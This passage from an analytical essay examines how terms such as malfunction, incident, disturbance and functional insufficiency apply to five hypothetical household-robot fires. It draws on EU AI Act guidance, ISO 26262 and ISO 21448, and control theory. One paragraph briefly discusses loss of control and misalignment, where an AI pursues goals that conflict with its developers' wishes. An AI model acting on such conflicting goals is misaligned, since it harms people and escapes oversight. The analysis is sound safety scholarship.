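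The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function "not performing as intended", or a system failing to achieve the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. Case 4 fits neither description well, because the robot placed things where its designers intended, and the provider may have promised nothing about hot surfaces in the documentation.

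The word "incident" might cover the fire instead, but the Act does not define it separately. According to the draft, other European rules generally define incidents by actual or potential harm, which would include any kitchen fire. The draft then describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. A provider reluctant to report case 4 could use this description to argue that the fire was not an incident, because the specification required the robot to use the hob.

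The draft's list of examples is broader and includes "unexpected system behaviour". This fits case 5, since the designers had not foreseen what the planner would do. It can also cover case 4, since the owner surely did not expect a towel on a hot hob. The Commission adds that readers should not draw a strict line between incidents and malfunctions. The provider would probably have to report both fires, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The draft quotes a definition from the EU's medical device rules that would leave less doubt, because it counts "any undesirable side-effect" as an incident. Such a side-effect is close to what Floridi and colleagues call misfunction.

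In May 2024, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, defined an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. This definition covers case 4 more directly. The fire resulted from using the robot, and the missing rule dates from its development, so the definition applies whether or not the robot malfunctioned.

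Whoever classifies the incident has to make that decision again. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for reports. One of the seven mandatory criteria is how the AI system relates to the incident. The system is a direct cause if its malfunction or erroneous output is the primary reason for the incident. If it functioned as intended but its developers made a mistake, its involvement is indirect and the category is human error.

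Case 4 fits developer error, so a report could list the robot's involvement as indirect even though its arm put the towel on the hob. The person reporting can select several categories and might add "failure to act", a form of direct involvement in which the system did not respond to an issue people expected it to handle. Anyone who counted only direct involvement could still miss many fires like case 4.

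The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "malfunctions" as one of three categories of risk from general-purpose AI, alongside malicious use and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. The report covers some models that control robots. If the robot in case 4 ran on such a model, the kitchen fire would belong under malfunctions, because nobody acted maliciously and a single fire is not a systemic risk.

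The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described reliability issues as arising from products that "fail to fulfil their intended function". This wording does not fit case 4 well, because the robot did clear the table. The 2026 edition defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions "as intended by the developer or user". This fits better because it includes what the user intended, and the owner never intended her towel to end up on a hot hob.

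The 2026 edition also puts loss of control under malfunctions, and considers it more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with what developers, users or society want. Case 5 looks like a small example of such a conflict, because the planner put warmth ahead of protecting the house. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where people could not regain control or could do so only at extreme cost, and treats today's unintended behaviour as a matter of reliability. Case 5 is also not clearly reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a shortcut without achieving the intended goal, because the heater would have warmed the room.

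*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "malfunction" even more broadly. It divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system "ceases to function as intended" without being misaligned. A planner that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would therefore be malfunctioning, although an engineer using the IFAC definition might see no irregularity in it. Case 4 also fits awkwardly under "pure malfunction", because "ceases" implies that the robot once functioned as intended, and it had never been able to recognise a hot hob as a bad place for a towel.

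### Which fires were malfunctions

The technical definitions give different answers for the five fires, and only Floridi and colleagues' covers all of them.

| Fire | Intermittent irregularity (IFAC) | Stage before degraded service (Parhami) | Departure from design intent (ISO 26262) | Dysfunction or misfunction (Floridi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Battery cell ignites | No, the damage is permanent | Yes | Yes | Dysfunction of the cell |
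| 2. Robot leaves the iron on | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Misfunction of the type |
| 3. Sun swamps the sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misfunction of the type |
| 4. No rule about hot surfaces | Possibly | No | Only if intent includes unstated wishes | Misfunction of the type |
| 5. Heater against the curtains | Possibly | Probably not | Only if intent includes unstated wishes | Misfunction of the type |

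"Malfunction" is a reasonable word for cases 1 to 3, despite IFAC's narrower usage in case 1, because in each case a part or program did not do what its designers meant it to do. The entry for case 2 in the last column follows Floridi and colleagues' argument, but "dysfunction" would be more natural because the program fell short of its specification.

For cases 4 and 5, "misfunction" is more accurate, because each robot caused avoidable harm while doing its job. Few engineers use the word, it is easy to mishear as "malfunction", and it does not show whether the specification or the planner needs repair. But an investigator who hears that a robot malfunctioned will probably look first for something that stopped working, and nothing had stopped working in these two fires. A law that requires companies to report only malfunctions could therefore miss both fires, unless it also covers harm from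 a robot's use.

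## Disturbance: trouble from outside and the limits of what was modelled

Sunlight caused the heat sensor's false reading in case 3, so a test after sunset would find nothing wrong with the sensor. Control engineers call such an influence a disturbance. IFAC defines a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input acting on a system, and a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" in a property or parameter of the system itself. A gust that pushes a drone sideways is a disturbance, whereas a broken rotor is a fault because it changes how the drone responds to every later command.

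Disturbances and faults usually need different remedies. An ordinary feedback controller repeatedly measures the system's behaviour and corrects it, which is enough to reduce the effect of many disturbances. For a small fault, engineers may only have to adjust the controller's settings, according to the textbook chapter *Fault Accommodation and Reconfiguration Methods*. If a sensor or an actuator (a part that produces movement) breaks down, they have to design a new control law.

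*Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) reports a simulation of such a switch. A 3 kg drone was following a circular path when one of its four rotors failed completely after 20 seconds. The drone could no longer control its rotation about all three axes independently, so a different controller took over and kept it on the path with its spin within limits.

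A drone that copes with faults may still have trouble with disturbances. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a drone that detects a failed rotor in flight and avoids obstacles by planning a route it can still fly. Strong wind could degrade its control, however, and the paper leaves that problem to future work.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

Control engineers often describe a robot's behaviour with the equation

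x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where x(t) is the state at step t, such as the robot's position, and u(t) is the command it carries out. The function f gives the state that should follow, and w(t) is the disturbance, which pushes the actual result away from the predicted one. Engineers do not know w(t) in advance, but they assume that it always lies in a stated set W. A fault, by contrast, changes f. In *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025), for instance, f consists of two matrices, and a fault replaces them with different ones at an unknown time.

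Under a robustness guarantee, the robot stays within its safety limits for every w in W, even in the worst combination of disturbances. It does not cover disturbances outside W, and it may not hold at all if f describes the robot or the kitchen wrongly.

Suppose the robot has to stay at least 30 cm from the hob. Let x be its true distance in centimetres and u the distance it tries to move, with positive values leading away from the hob, so that f(x, u) = x + u. The wheels may slip by up to 2 cm per step, so W contains every value from −2 to 2. The robot's estimate of its own position may also be wrong by up to 3 cm. If it plans each step to end at an estimated 35 cm or more, its true distance afterwards is at least

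35 − 3 − 2 = 30 cm.

The same reasoning applies to the next step, so the robot never comes too close if it starts outside the limit and can back away by up to 8 cm in one step. But if the wheels hit a patch of cooking oil and slide 8 cm, the true distance could fall to 24 cm. This would not contradict the guarantee, because an 8 cm slide is outside W.

The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the 2 cm figure. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes finding such bounds as "an important step of the control design". If engineers measured the slip only on dry tiles, the guarantee covers only dry tiles.

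### The sun and the hob

The sunlight in Case 3 was a disturbance because it came from outside and the robot had no information about it or control over it. Since the light affected a measurement, engineers would add its effect to the sensor reading instead of to the robot's state. Suppose the designers had allowed for errors of up to 5 °C in either direction. The sun made a hot hob look cold, an error far outside that range, so a guarantee based on the range would not have applied. In ISO 21448 terms, the low sun would be a triggering condition. The designers could shield the sensor or have the robot stop whenever bright light swamps the reading.

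Case 4 is different because a disturbance has to be unknown, whereas the hob was in its usual place and the robot correctly detected that it was hot. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) similarly describes disturbances as "non-measurable" signals that impair a system's performance, and gives the example of wind turbulence acting on an aircraft.

The robot's movements in case 4 also went as the model predicted. The robot put the towel on the hob as intended, so w was close to zero. A model like the one above can predict where objects end up, but it has no state that corresponds to a fire unless f also describes how a hot hob heats cloth. The hob is an ordinary part of the kitchen, but neither f nor W describes the danger it poses to a towel. Case 5 has a similar gap. The planner estimated how a heater warms the air, so its model must have covered that,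 but apparently not how a heater warms a curtain.

### A robot that changes its own kitchen

A household robot changes the surroundings that later act on it, whereas a gust of wind does not depend on what a drone did a minute earlier. Suppose a household robot mops the floor and then slips by 8 cm on the wet tiles. The slip counts as a disturbance in the model even though the robot caused it. If engineers had measured slip only in a kitchen that no robot had mopped, they would have chosen too small a set W.

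Engineers could instead make the wetness of the floor part of the state x, so that f predicts more slip after mopping. The floor would then belong to the modelled system, and only the remaining variation would count as disturbance. They face the same choice with the heater in case 5, which is part of the robot's surroundings until the robot starts pushing it about. Avižienis and colleagues admit that their concepts are surprisingly difficult to clarify when a system's boundaries are uncertain. When a robot can move much of what is in a kitchen, engineers have to decide where the boundary lies, and that decision determines what counts as a disturbance.

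### Robustness and fault tolerance

Lussier and colleagues (2005) distinguish robustness from fault tolerance. A robust robot copes with adverse situations not caused by faults, such as a chair in an unexpected place, while a fault-tolerant robot copes with faults, such as a broken wheel. By these definitions, the drone that can fly with a failed rotor is fault-tolerant but not robust to strong wind.

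Avižienis and colleagues classify many outside influences, including radiation and power surges, as external faults. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. An external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw with a physical influence that "exploits" a lack of shielding. In case 3, the sunlight would be the external fault and the unshielded sensor the vulnerability.

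The choice of words affects where investigators look. If they call the sunlight a disturbance, they will probably check whether it was within the range the designers allowed for. If they call it an external fault, they also have to look for a weakness in the robot. Looking for that weakness is useful because designers can't control the sunlight, but they can make the robot less vulnerable to it, for example by shielding a sensor.

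The same habit could mislead them in case 4. Suppose the owner had left the hob on by mistake. An investigator could classify her mistake as an external fault and the missing rule as the vulnerability. The maker might then use this to put most of the blame on her, although people often leave hobs on. Under Lussier and colleagues' definitions, a hot hob is more naturally a situation a robust kitchen robot should handle.

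With either vocabulary, somebody has to state what the robot must withstand. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a dependability specification may have an incomplete description of the environment or list of expected faults. They say a system lacks "fault assumption coverage" if the faults that occur differ from those its designers assumed. A control engineer has the same problem when a disturbance falls outside W.

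### Why not make W larger?

A designer who worries about cooking oil could raise the bound on slip from 2 cm to 10 cm. Raising the bound is often sensible, but it restricts what the robot can do. Suppose the robot can reach the table only from a position an estimated 50 cm from the hob. It has to stay 30 cm from the hob and allow 3 cm for error in its estimate, which leaves 17 cm for slip. If W allows for more slip than that, the robot cannot clear the table without breaking its guarantee. If W also included somebody picking the robot up and setting it down on the hob, no action would be safe, including standing still.

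A larger W can also hide faults. Engineers can detect a fault by comparing the robot's movements with those that f predicts. Suppose a damaged wheel carries the robot 10 cm too far at every step. If the bound on slip is 2 cm, they would soon notice the fault, but if it is 17 cm, the same movements could be ordinary slip. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) defines a fault as undetectable, relative to a set of disturbances, if some disturbance in the set can mask its effect.

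Avižienis and colleagues count unjustifiably high requirements as specification faults because they raise development costs and may cause a project to fail. They mention a planned US air traffic control system that was at first allowed only three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

Designers can keep W small by narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions in which they intend the robot to work), for example by excluding wet floors. But this too requires them to know which conditions matter.

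No bound on slip, however wide, would have prevented the fire in case 4, because a range of slip values does not cover the risk of towels catching fire. Designers have to think of hot surfaces before they can model them, set limits on them or keep the robot away from them.

### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

Dogramadzi and colleagues developed a method for finding such things after an older one had proved inadequate. In six sessions in 2011, they had used the older method to analyse a planned robot waiter, going through its tasks with guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "subtle", each of which suggests a way for a function to go wrong. The guidewords helped them find errors inside the robot, but not think of what it might meet in a café. Without knowing that, they could not judge how serious an error would be, because a robot that crosses a room too fast might hit a chair or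 a child.

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) starts with the surroundings instead. Analysts survey the place where the robot will work and list what it might encounter, including things unrelated to its task. For each one, they work out how the robot would interact with it, what harm could result and how to prevent that harm. In *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, Harper (2022), who helped develop ESHA, recommends it or an equivalent over older methods for construction robots.

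ESHA uses broad classes, based partly on how things appear to the robot's sensors, because a list of every individual thing would never end. Environmental features include floors, doors and ambient conditions such as light. Objects may look like points, lines, surfaces or solid volumes. Agents, which include people, animals and other robots, move with a purpose. In the kitchen, the hob would be an object and the low sun would be an ambient condition.

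Dogramadzi and colleagues report three small trials.

| Robot | Analysts | Some hazards they found | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café waiter | Four workshop participants | Slipping on spilt liquid or broken glass; falling at a doorstep | Less than two hours' work; participants needed the developers' guidance |
| Search-and-rescue robot | Workshop participants with no previous training in hazard analysis | Failing to detect a fire; driving over a drop and injuring people below | Too little experience of rescue work |
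| Guide robot for a care home | Mainly one student | Failing to notice stairs and falling down them | No survey of a real care home |

As safety measures for the stairs, the student suggested a sensor pointing at the floor, a baby gate and training for users. For the drop, the workshop group suggested hooks on the back of the robot to catch the edge.

Participants in the search-and-rescue session said ESHA prompted them to consider issues they might otherwise have overlooked, but the trials did not measure how many hazards the analysts missed. Dogramadzi and colleagues planned a complete analysis of one robot to test whether the method could find all reasonably foreseeable hazards.

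The student's list of things in a care home suggests how ESHA might have helped with the household fires. It includes natural light, which could have led an analyst to the low sun in case 3. It also includes cookers, but only as a source of chemicals or odours, not heat. A guide robot does not put things down on cookers, so the student had less reason to think of heat. An analyst who reused the entry for a table-clearing robot could have missed the danger in case 4. Somebody who surveyed a real kitchen while dinner was cooking would probably have noticed it.

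ESHA seems less suited to dangers that arise from two things together, as in case 5. Each worksheet entry starts from a single thing, so analysts could list the heater and the curtains separately without considering what happens when the robot puts one against the other. Checking every pair would help, but a kitchen with 50 things has 1,225 pairs, and some dangers involve three or more.

Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that the number of combinations may make the method impractical, that nobody has proved its original classes complete, and that most of their workshop participants were not safety practitioners. They propose to rebuild the classes on a formal ontology, a logically organised system of categories. They expect to complete its most abstract level, but think that gaps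 may appear once analysts apply it to real places. Roads, for example, can combine junctions, bends and straight sections in an open-ended number of ways. Analysts would at least know where the gaps were, which would turn some "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns".

Dogramadzi and colleagues believe ESHA can help designers show they have taken all reasonably foreseeable steps to identify hazards for simple robots, which perform a few tasks in predictable places. They expect finding every interaction by hand to become too expensive as robots take on more tasks in more places. They conclude that a truly dependable robot will have to identify new features of its surroundings while it works, and work out how to stay safe around them.

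## Functional insufficiency: a standard's name for harm without a fault

Carmakers met the problem in case 4 when they began to sell driver-assistance systems, which watch the road and may brake or steer for the driver. A radar may mistake a drinks can for a car and trigger an emergency stop on a clear road, even though every part works and the software meets its specification. Engineers could not attribute such a stop to a fault, so some began to use the term "functional insufficiency", which is now central to ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles.

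### From an airbag to a standard

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at Bosch, a car-parts maker, and TÜV SÜD, a testing company, explained why the industry needed the term in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. ISO 26262, published in November 2011, contained methods for preventing and controlling hardware and software failures. They found no method in it for systems whose designers had relied on too simple a picture of the world.

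One of their examples comes from a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009. An airbag should open in a crash, but its sensors measure only acceleration, so the designers specified that it should open above a certain threshold. A pothole pushed the acceleration above that threshold, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. The program had followed its specification, but the designers had wrongly assumed that only a crash would produce such acceleration. The designers of the aircraft at Warsaw had made a similar mistake about the world.

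Designers of emergency braking systems cannot avoid such assumptions. Spanfelner and colleagues estimate that a system relying on physics alone could predict a collision with certainty only a few hundred milliseconds beforehand. Braking early enough to be useful requires assumptions about reaction times, tyres and what other drivers will do, and some of these will sometimes be false. Better sensors help, but tuning a system to catch more real collisions also makes it brake more often for harmless objects such as drinks cans. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore proposed that makers estimate how often these weaknesses cause danger and show that the rate is acceptably low. Two of the Bosch engineers had already used the German term, "funktionale Unzulänglichkeit", in the title of a 2009 workshop paper.

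Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the next edition of ISO 26262 to cover insufficiencies, but ISO wrote a separate standard. Work on it began in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). A preliminary version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), dealt mainly with emergency braking and driver assistance. The full standard (ISO, 2022), published that June, covers every level up to full automation. It leaves out functions, such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted test methods.

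Regulators have since given carmakers reason to follow the standard. Putze and colleagues report that United Nations rules on automated lane keeping require auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. ISO is preparing a second edition, so far with the same scope as the 2022 edition. According to its public entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, ISO registered the project on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

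### From triggering condition to harm

The standard covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO sets out a chain of cause and effect that leads to harm. In one example, a car is on a motorway when its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

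The chain begins with a triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction. Here it is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. This condition activates a functional insufficiency, the system's poor accuracy in recognising objects. The recognition software then misclassifies the sign as a vehicle, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The needless braking is the hazardous behaviour, and the hazard is that another vehicle could hit the car from behind. Harm also depends on the surroundings, such as a lorry following closely, and on whether the people involved can react in time.

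A functional insufficiency may lie in the specification or in performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, such as an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes in the same way. Putze and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car behind a lorry that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe only part of the lorry's load, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car does not increase its distance. If the ice falls, the car carries out a badly specified evasive manoeuvre, which is an insufficiency of specification.

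### A hazard without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", defining a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". If "vehicle" is changed to "robot", the definition covers a robot putting a towel on a hot hob, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

Neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", which leaves a gap in the new wording. ISO's diagrams show it as behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause and that may lead to a hazard. But the definitions of functional insufficiency and hazard both rely on hazardous behaviour, so they are circular, as Putze and colleagues point out. To decide whether laying a towel on the hob was hazardous behaviour, an analyst would first have to know whether it could lead to a hazard, and a hazard is something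 that hazardous behaviour causes.

Putze and colleagues fix this by defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, as the ISO/IEC guide on safety does, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The towel on the hob then qualifies, because burning cloth can injure people. But they keep the ISO standard's narrow definition of harm, which, like that of ISO 26262, includes injury to people but not damage to property, so a burnt kitchen with nobody hurt involves no harm.

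The word "intended" is also misleading here. ISO defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality", whereas Avižienis and colleagues use "function" for what people intend. Under ISO's definition, the robot in case 4 was performing its intended functionality when it put the towel on the hob. ISO accounts for people's wishes in its definition of unreasonable risk, which depends on what is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Somebody still has to judge whether society accepts the risk, but nobody has to show that the robot departed from its specification.

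### The chain in three fires

ISO 21448 covers only mass-produced road vehicles, so it applies to a kitchen robot only by analogy. Suppose also that smoke from each fire injured a neighbour.

| Step | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Low sun shines on the heat sensor while the hob is hot | The hot hob is the nearest flat surface with room | The owner wants the room warm fast, and cold air comes in at a curtained window |
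| Functional insufficiency | The sensor cannot measure heat in strong light | The specification has no rule about hot surfaces | The planner does not account for heat reaching the curtains |
| Hazardous behaviour | Robot lays a towel on the hot hob | Robot lays a towel on the hot hob | Robot pushes the heater against the curtains and turns it up full |
| Hazard | Cloth heating on the hob | Cloth heating on the hob | Curtains heating beside the heater |

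Case 4 fits most easily. It resembles an ISO example in which an incomplete specification of the following distance for adaptive cruise control lets a car drive too close to the vehicle in front.

Case 3 looks like a performance insufficiency, but the classification depends on what the designers required of the heat sensor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, classify a badly chosen detection range as an insufficiency of specification in a component, and a poor detection rate as a performance insufficiency. If the designers never required the sensor to work in sunlight, its specification was insufficient. If they did require it, and even the best available sensor could not meet the requirement, the sensor had a performance insufficiency. If this particular sensor fell short because its maker had left off a filter, it had an ordinary fault.

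Czarnecki and Kuwajima also add time to the model. A car that misses an obstacle for one camera frame can brake slightly harder afterwards, but one that misses it throughout the approach will hit it. They therefore look for sequences of errors that are long or large enough to cause hazardous behaviour. In case 3, taking ten readings before letting go of the towel would help the robot cope with a brief flash of light, but not with low sun that shines on the sensor for twenty minutes.

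Finding the error is harder in case 5. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that engineers can compare what a car perceives with what is really there, but have no such ground truth for a plan. They can only assess the plan's quality or compare it with a desired policy. The robot's makers had no policy on where a heater should go, so someone would have to write one before anyone could measure how far the plan departed from it.

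Where engineers look for the insufficiency affects how they fix it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) examines a car's trajectory planner that uses model predictive control, in which the planner predicts the results of possible movements and calculates which is best. The analysis concentrates on insufficiencies in the planner, although they may also exist in the system as a whole. For the robot in case 5, engineers who looked at the whole robot might add a rule about heaters and things that burn. Engineers who looked at the planner might change it to predict how hot the curtains will get. Either change could have prevented this fire, but better prediction helps only if the planner is also designed to avoid heating the curtains.

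### Operational design domain

A maker can also narrow a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", and that the conditions may concern place, time, the surroundings or the system itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. For a household robot, the domain might be indoor rooms with dry floors and the hob switched off.

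That last condition doesn't remove case 4 from the analysis ISO 21448 requires, even though the robot would no longer be meant to work near a hot hob. An owner who uses a system outside the domain in its manual commits what ISO calls direct misuse, whether or not the system could have detected the problem and refused to start. If the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, the maker has to consider it as a potential triggering condition. People often forget to switch a hob off, so the maker would have to analyse what the robot does with a towel when they forget.

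A restriction is more useful if the robot can check it. The robot in case 4 had a working heat sensor and could have refused to start while the hob was hot. ISO describes a similar response for cars. When a car leaves its operational design domain or detects an insufficiency, the driver may take over, or the system may bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". For a robot in an empty house, the minimal risk condition might be to stay where it is and keep hold of the towel.

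### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. ISO gives the fullest account in the 2019 version, where it numbers the areas and calls scenarios "safe" or "unsafe".

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: towel on a cold table | Area 2: towel on a hot hob, once testers have seen it |
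| Unknown | Area 4: harmless situations nobody has considered | Area 3: towel on a hot hob, before anyone has thought of it |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. Improving the function or restricting its use then moves the scenario to area 1. They aim to show that the risk from the remaining hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the 2022 edition's version of this "ultimate goal", which asks for an argument that the residual risk is "sufficiently low".

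Developers can test the scenarios in area 2 directly, but area 3 is harder because its scenarios are unknown. ISO recommends systematic analysis, dedicated experiments and long trials, and asks developers to shrink area 3 as far as they can with "an acceptable level of effort".

A calculation shows why long trials are not enough. Suppose that the hob is both hot and the nearest free surface on one occasion in 10,000 when a robot clears a table. If the maker runs 1,000 independent trials under ordinary conditions, the probability that none of them includes this situation is

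(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

The maker would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of encountering it, but an engineer who thought to test with a hot hob could find the problem in one trial.

The four areas do not distinguish between things nobody could have foreseen and things the developers didn't think about. Before the fire in case 4, the towel on the hob was in area 3 because the maker had not identified it, although any cook could have. Calling the danger an "unknown hazardous scenario" in a report could therefore make a careless omission sound like bad luck. An investigator should also ask who could have known, as a European court would when considering the development-risk defence.

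### Which fires are within the scope

ISO 21448 excludes hazards related to fire, smoke and heat "unless directly caused by the intended functionality" of electrical and electronic systems. The 2019 version had no such exclusion in its scope. The exclusion appeared in the draft that ISO (2021) circulated before the full standard, and the current revision keeps it. ISO gives no reason for it in the text, but a plausible one is that other standards deal with overheating batteries and wiring.

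Cases 1 and 2 are outside the scope of ISO 21448. The battery fire in case 1 did not result from anything the robot was specified to do. In case 2, the robot departed from its specification because of a programming mistake, and the standard leaves such faults to ISO 26262.

The exception most clearly covers case 4, because the specification required the robot to put the towel on the hob. "Directly" is better read as separating fires that start with a system's behaviour from fires that start in its hardware. A maker could object that the hob caused the fire directly and the robot only indirectly, but on that reading the exception would apply to hardly anything except machines whose function is to produce heat. On the broader reading, case 5 is probably within the scope too, since the specification allowed the robot to move the heater and switch it on, although it did not require the robot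 to put the heater by the curtains.

Read literally, the exception for fire does not apply to case 3. The intended functionality is the specified functionality, and the specification forbade laying cloth on a hot hob, so the specified functionality did not cause the fire. ISO's definition of SOTIF refers to insufficiencies of the intended functionality "or its implementation", but the exception leaves out "or its implementation". I doubt that ISO meant to exclude a fire caused by a sensor's limits, since such limits are among the main subjects of the standard.

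### A systematic fault under another name?

The introduction to ISO 21448 concedes that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, but distinguishes the two by the measures they require. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a vehicle depart from it. ISO 21448 adds measures for cases where the functionality itself is unsafe or the technology is not good enough.

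This concession supports the argument that the two standards divide the work without describing different kinds of thing. The missing rule in case 4 already counts as a systematic fault, and the sensor's weakness in strong light could count as one too, since every robot of that model shares it. The chain in ISO 21448 also closely matches the one that Avižienis and colleagues describe. An insufficiency whose triggering condition has not occurred resembles a dormant fault, the wrong output resembles an error, and hazardous behaviour is a failure if engineers judge failure by purpose.

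Some engineers already use the older words for the same things. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe "safety faults" that come from insufficient specifications and limited technology, treat hazardous behaviours as failures, and adapt fault trees to analyse them. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, University of York guidance on automated driving, Hawkins lists "systematic errors in the functional specification and design" among the causes of dangerous deviations. Case 4 would fit under that heading without a new term.

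The reply is that functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults need such different measures that a shared word would mislead people. Engineers look for ordinary systematic faults by comparing each stage of development with the specification before it. Spanfelner and colleagues explain why this does not work for a neural network, which developers train on examples. Checking that every untrained neuron behaves as it should does not show whether the trained network will recognise a pedestrian, so testers have to test the finished system in many situations and estimate how often it goes wrong.

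"Fault" also suggests something that engineers can remove. If a radar sometimes mistakes drinks cans for cars, engineers may have no way to eliminate the mistakes without making the system miss real cars. The maker then has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. If the maker called every remaining mistake a fault, no such system could be free of faults, and the word would no longer help anyone decide whether to sell the system.

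I find this reply convincing for performance insufficiencies but not for the missing rule in case 4. The designers could have closed that gap with one extra line in the specification, without making the robot less useful. "Specification fault" describes the gap at least as well as "insufficiency of specification", and makes it clearer that somebody should have done better. Spanfelner and colleagues partly agree. They write that an insufficiency is no longer a systematic error from the viewpoint of the software design, but that from the viewpoint of the safety goals "there is indeed a systematic error".

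The boundary is also unclear when a mistake occurs partway through development. Suppose that, before the fire in case 2, the robot's specification had required it to switch the iron off, but the engineer who turned this into detailed software requirements left the step out. The programmer then implemented those requirements perfectly. The robot departed from its specified functionality, so ISO 26262 applies. But ISO also counts gaps in derived requirements as insufficiencies of specification, so ISO 21448 seems to apply as well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise treat risks from functional insufficiencies of components as covered by both standards.

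In practice, analysts can often separate faults from insufficiencies. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) starts from 103 scenarios in which a hazard could arise. It keeps 55 that might involve triggering conditions and sets aside the rest, mostly because they involve faults in physical control units or communication networks. Those cases were easy to classify because something had broken. For the control units, the analysts found it unnecessary to distinguish mistakes in an algorithm from shortcomings in its model of the world, because they could not tell the possible causes apart. An investigator would need that distinction to decide whether a planner like the one in case 5 had a fault or an insufficiency.

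### Insufficient only if it contributes to danger

ISO defines a functional insufficiency as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers failures to prevent certain kinds of misuse. A gap in a specification that never leads to anything dangerous is therefore not an insufficiency. Until engineers establish that a gap can contribute to danger, ISO suggests calling it a "potential functional insufficiency", and the title of the standard's clause on finding these problems uses that term.

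This could make the term seem useful only after a fire. Before the fire in case 4, an engineer who noticed that the specification had no rule about hot surfaces could have reported only a potential insufficiency, which a manager with a deadline might find easier to put off than a fault.

Engineers can settle the question without anyone being hurt, because hazardous behaviour comes before harm in the chain. They only have to show that the robot will put a towel on a hot hob, which they could do in a simulation or in a trial with a fireproof cloth. ISO also allows for insufficiencies that are still unknown, which implies that they can exist before anyone has evidence of them. On that reading, the robot in case 4 had an insufficiency from the day it left the factory, and "potential" would describe only what the engineers could show at the time.

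Deciding which gaps to investigate is harder, because any of the endlessly many missing rules might count as a potential insufficiency until someone examines it. The definition does not help engineers choose, so they have to rely on hazard analysis and their own knowledge of kitchens, as they do when looking for omission faults.

ISO applies the term "insufficiency of specification" to the specification itself, "possibly incomplete", rather than to a particular missing rule. The advantage is that an investigator can call the specification in case 5 insufficient without first deciding whether it should have had a rule about heaters, a rule about curtains or a general limit on what the planner may do. The disadvantage is that this finding does not show the maker what to change.

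### Beyond driver assistance

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends the term to artificial intelligence in cars. It adapts ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctioning AI, extends ISO 21448 to deal with AI's functional insufficiencies, and proposes a causal model of those insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out because the AI does not need to understand its surroundings, such as a controller that uses AI to improve an engine's performance. The scope, which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) reproduces, lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" side by side, so it still separates insufficiencies from systematic faults.

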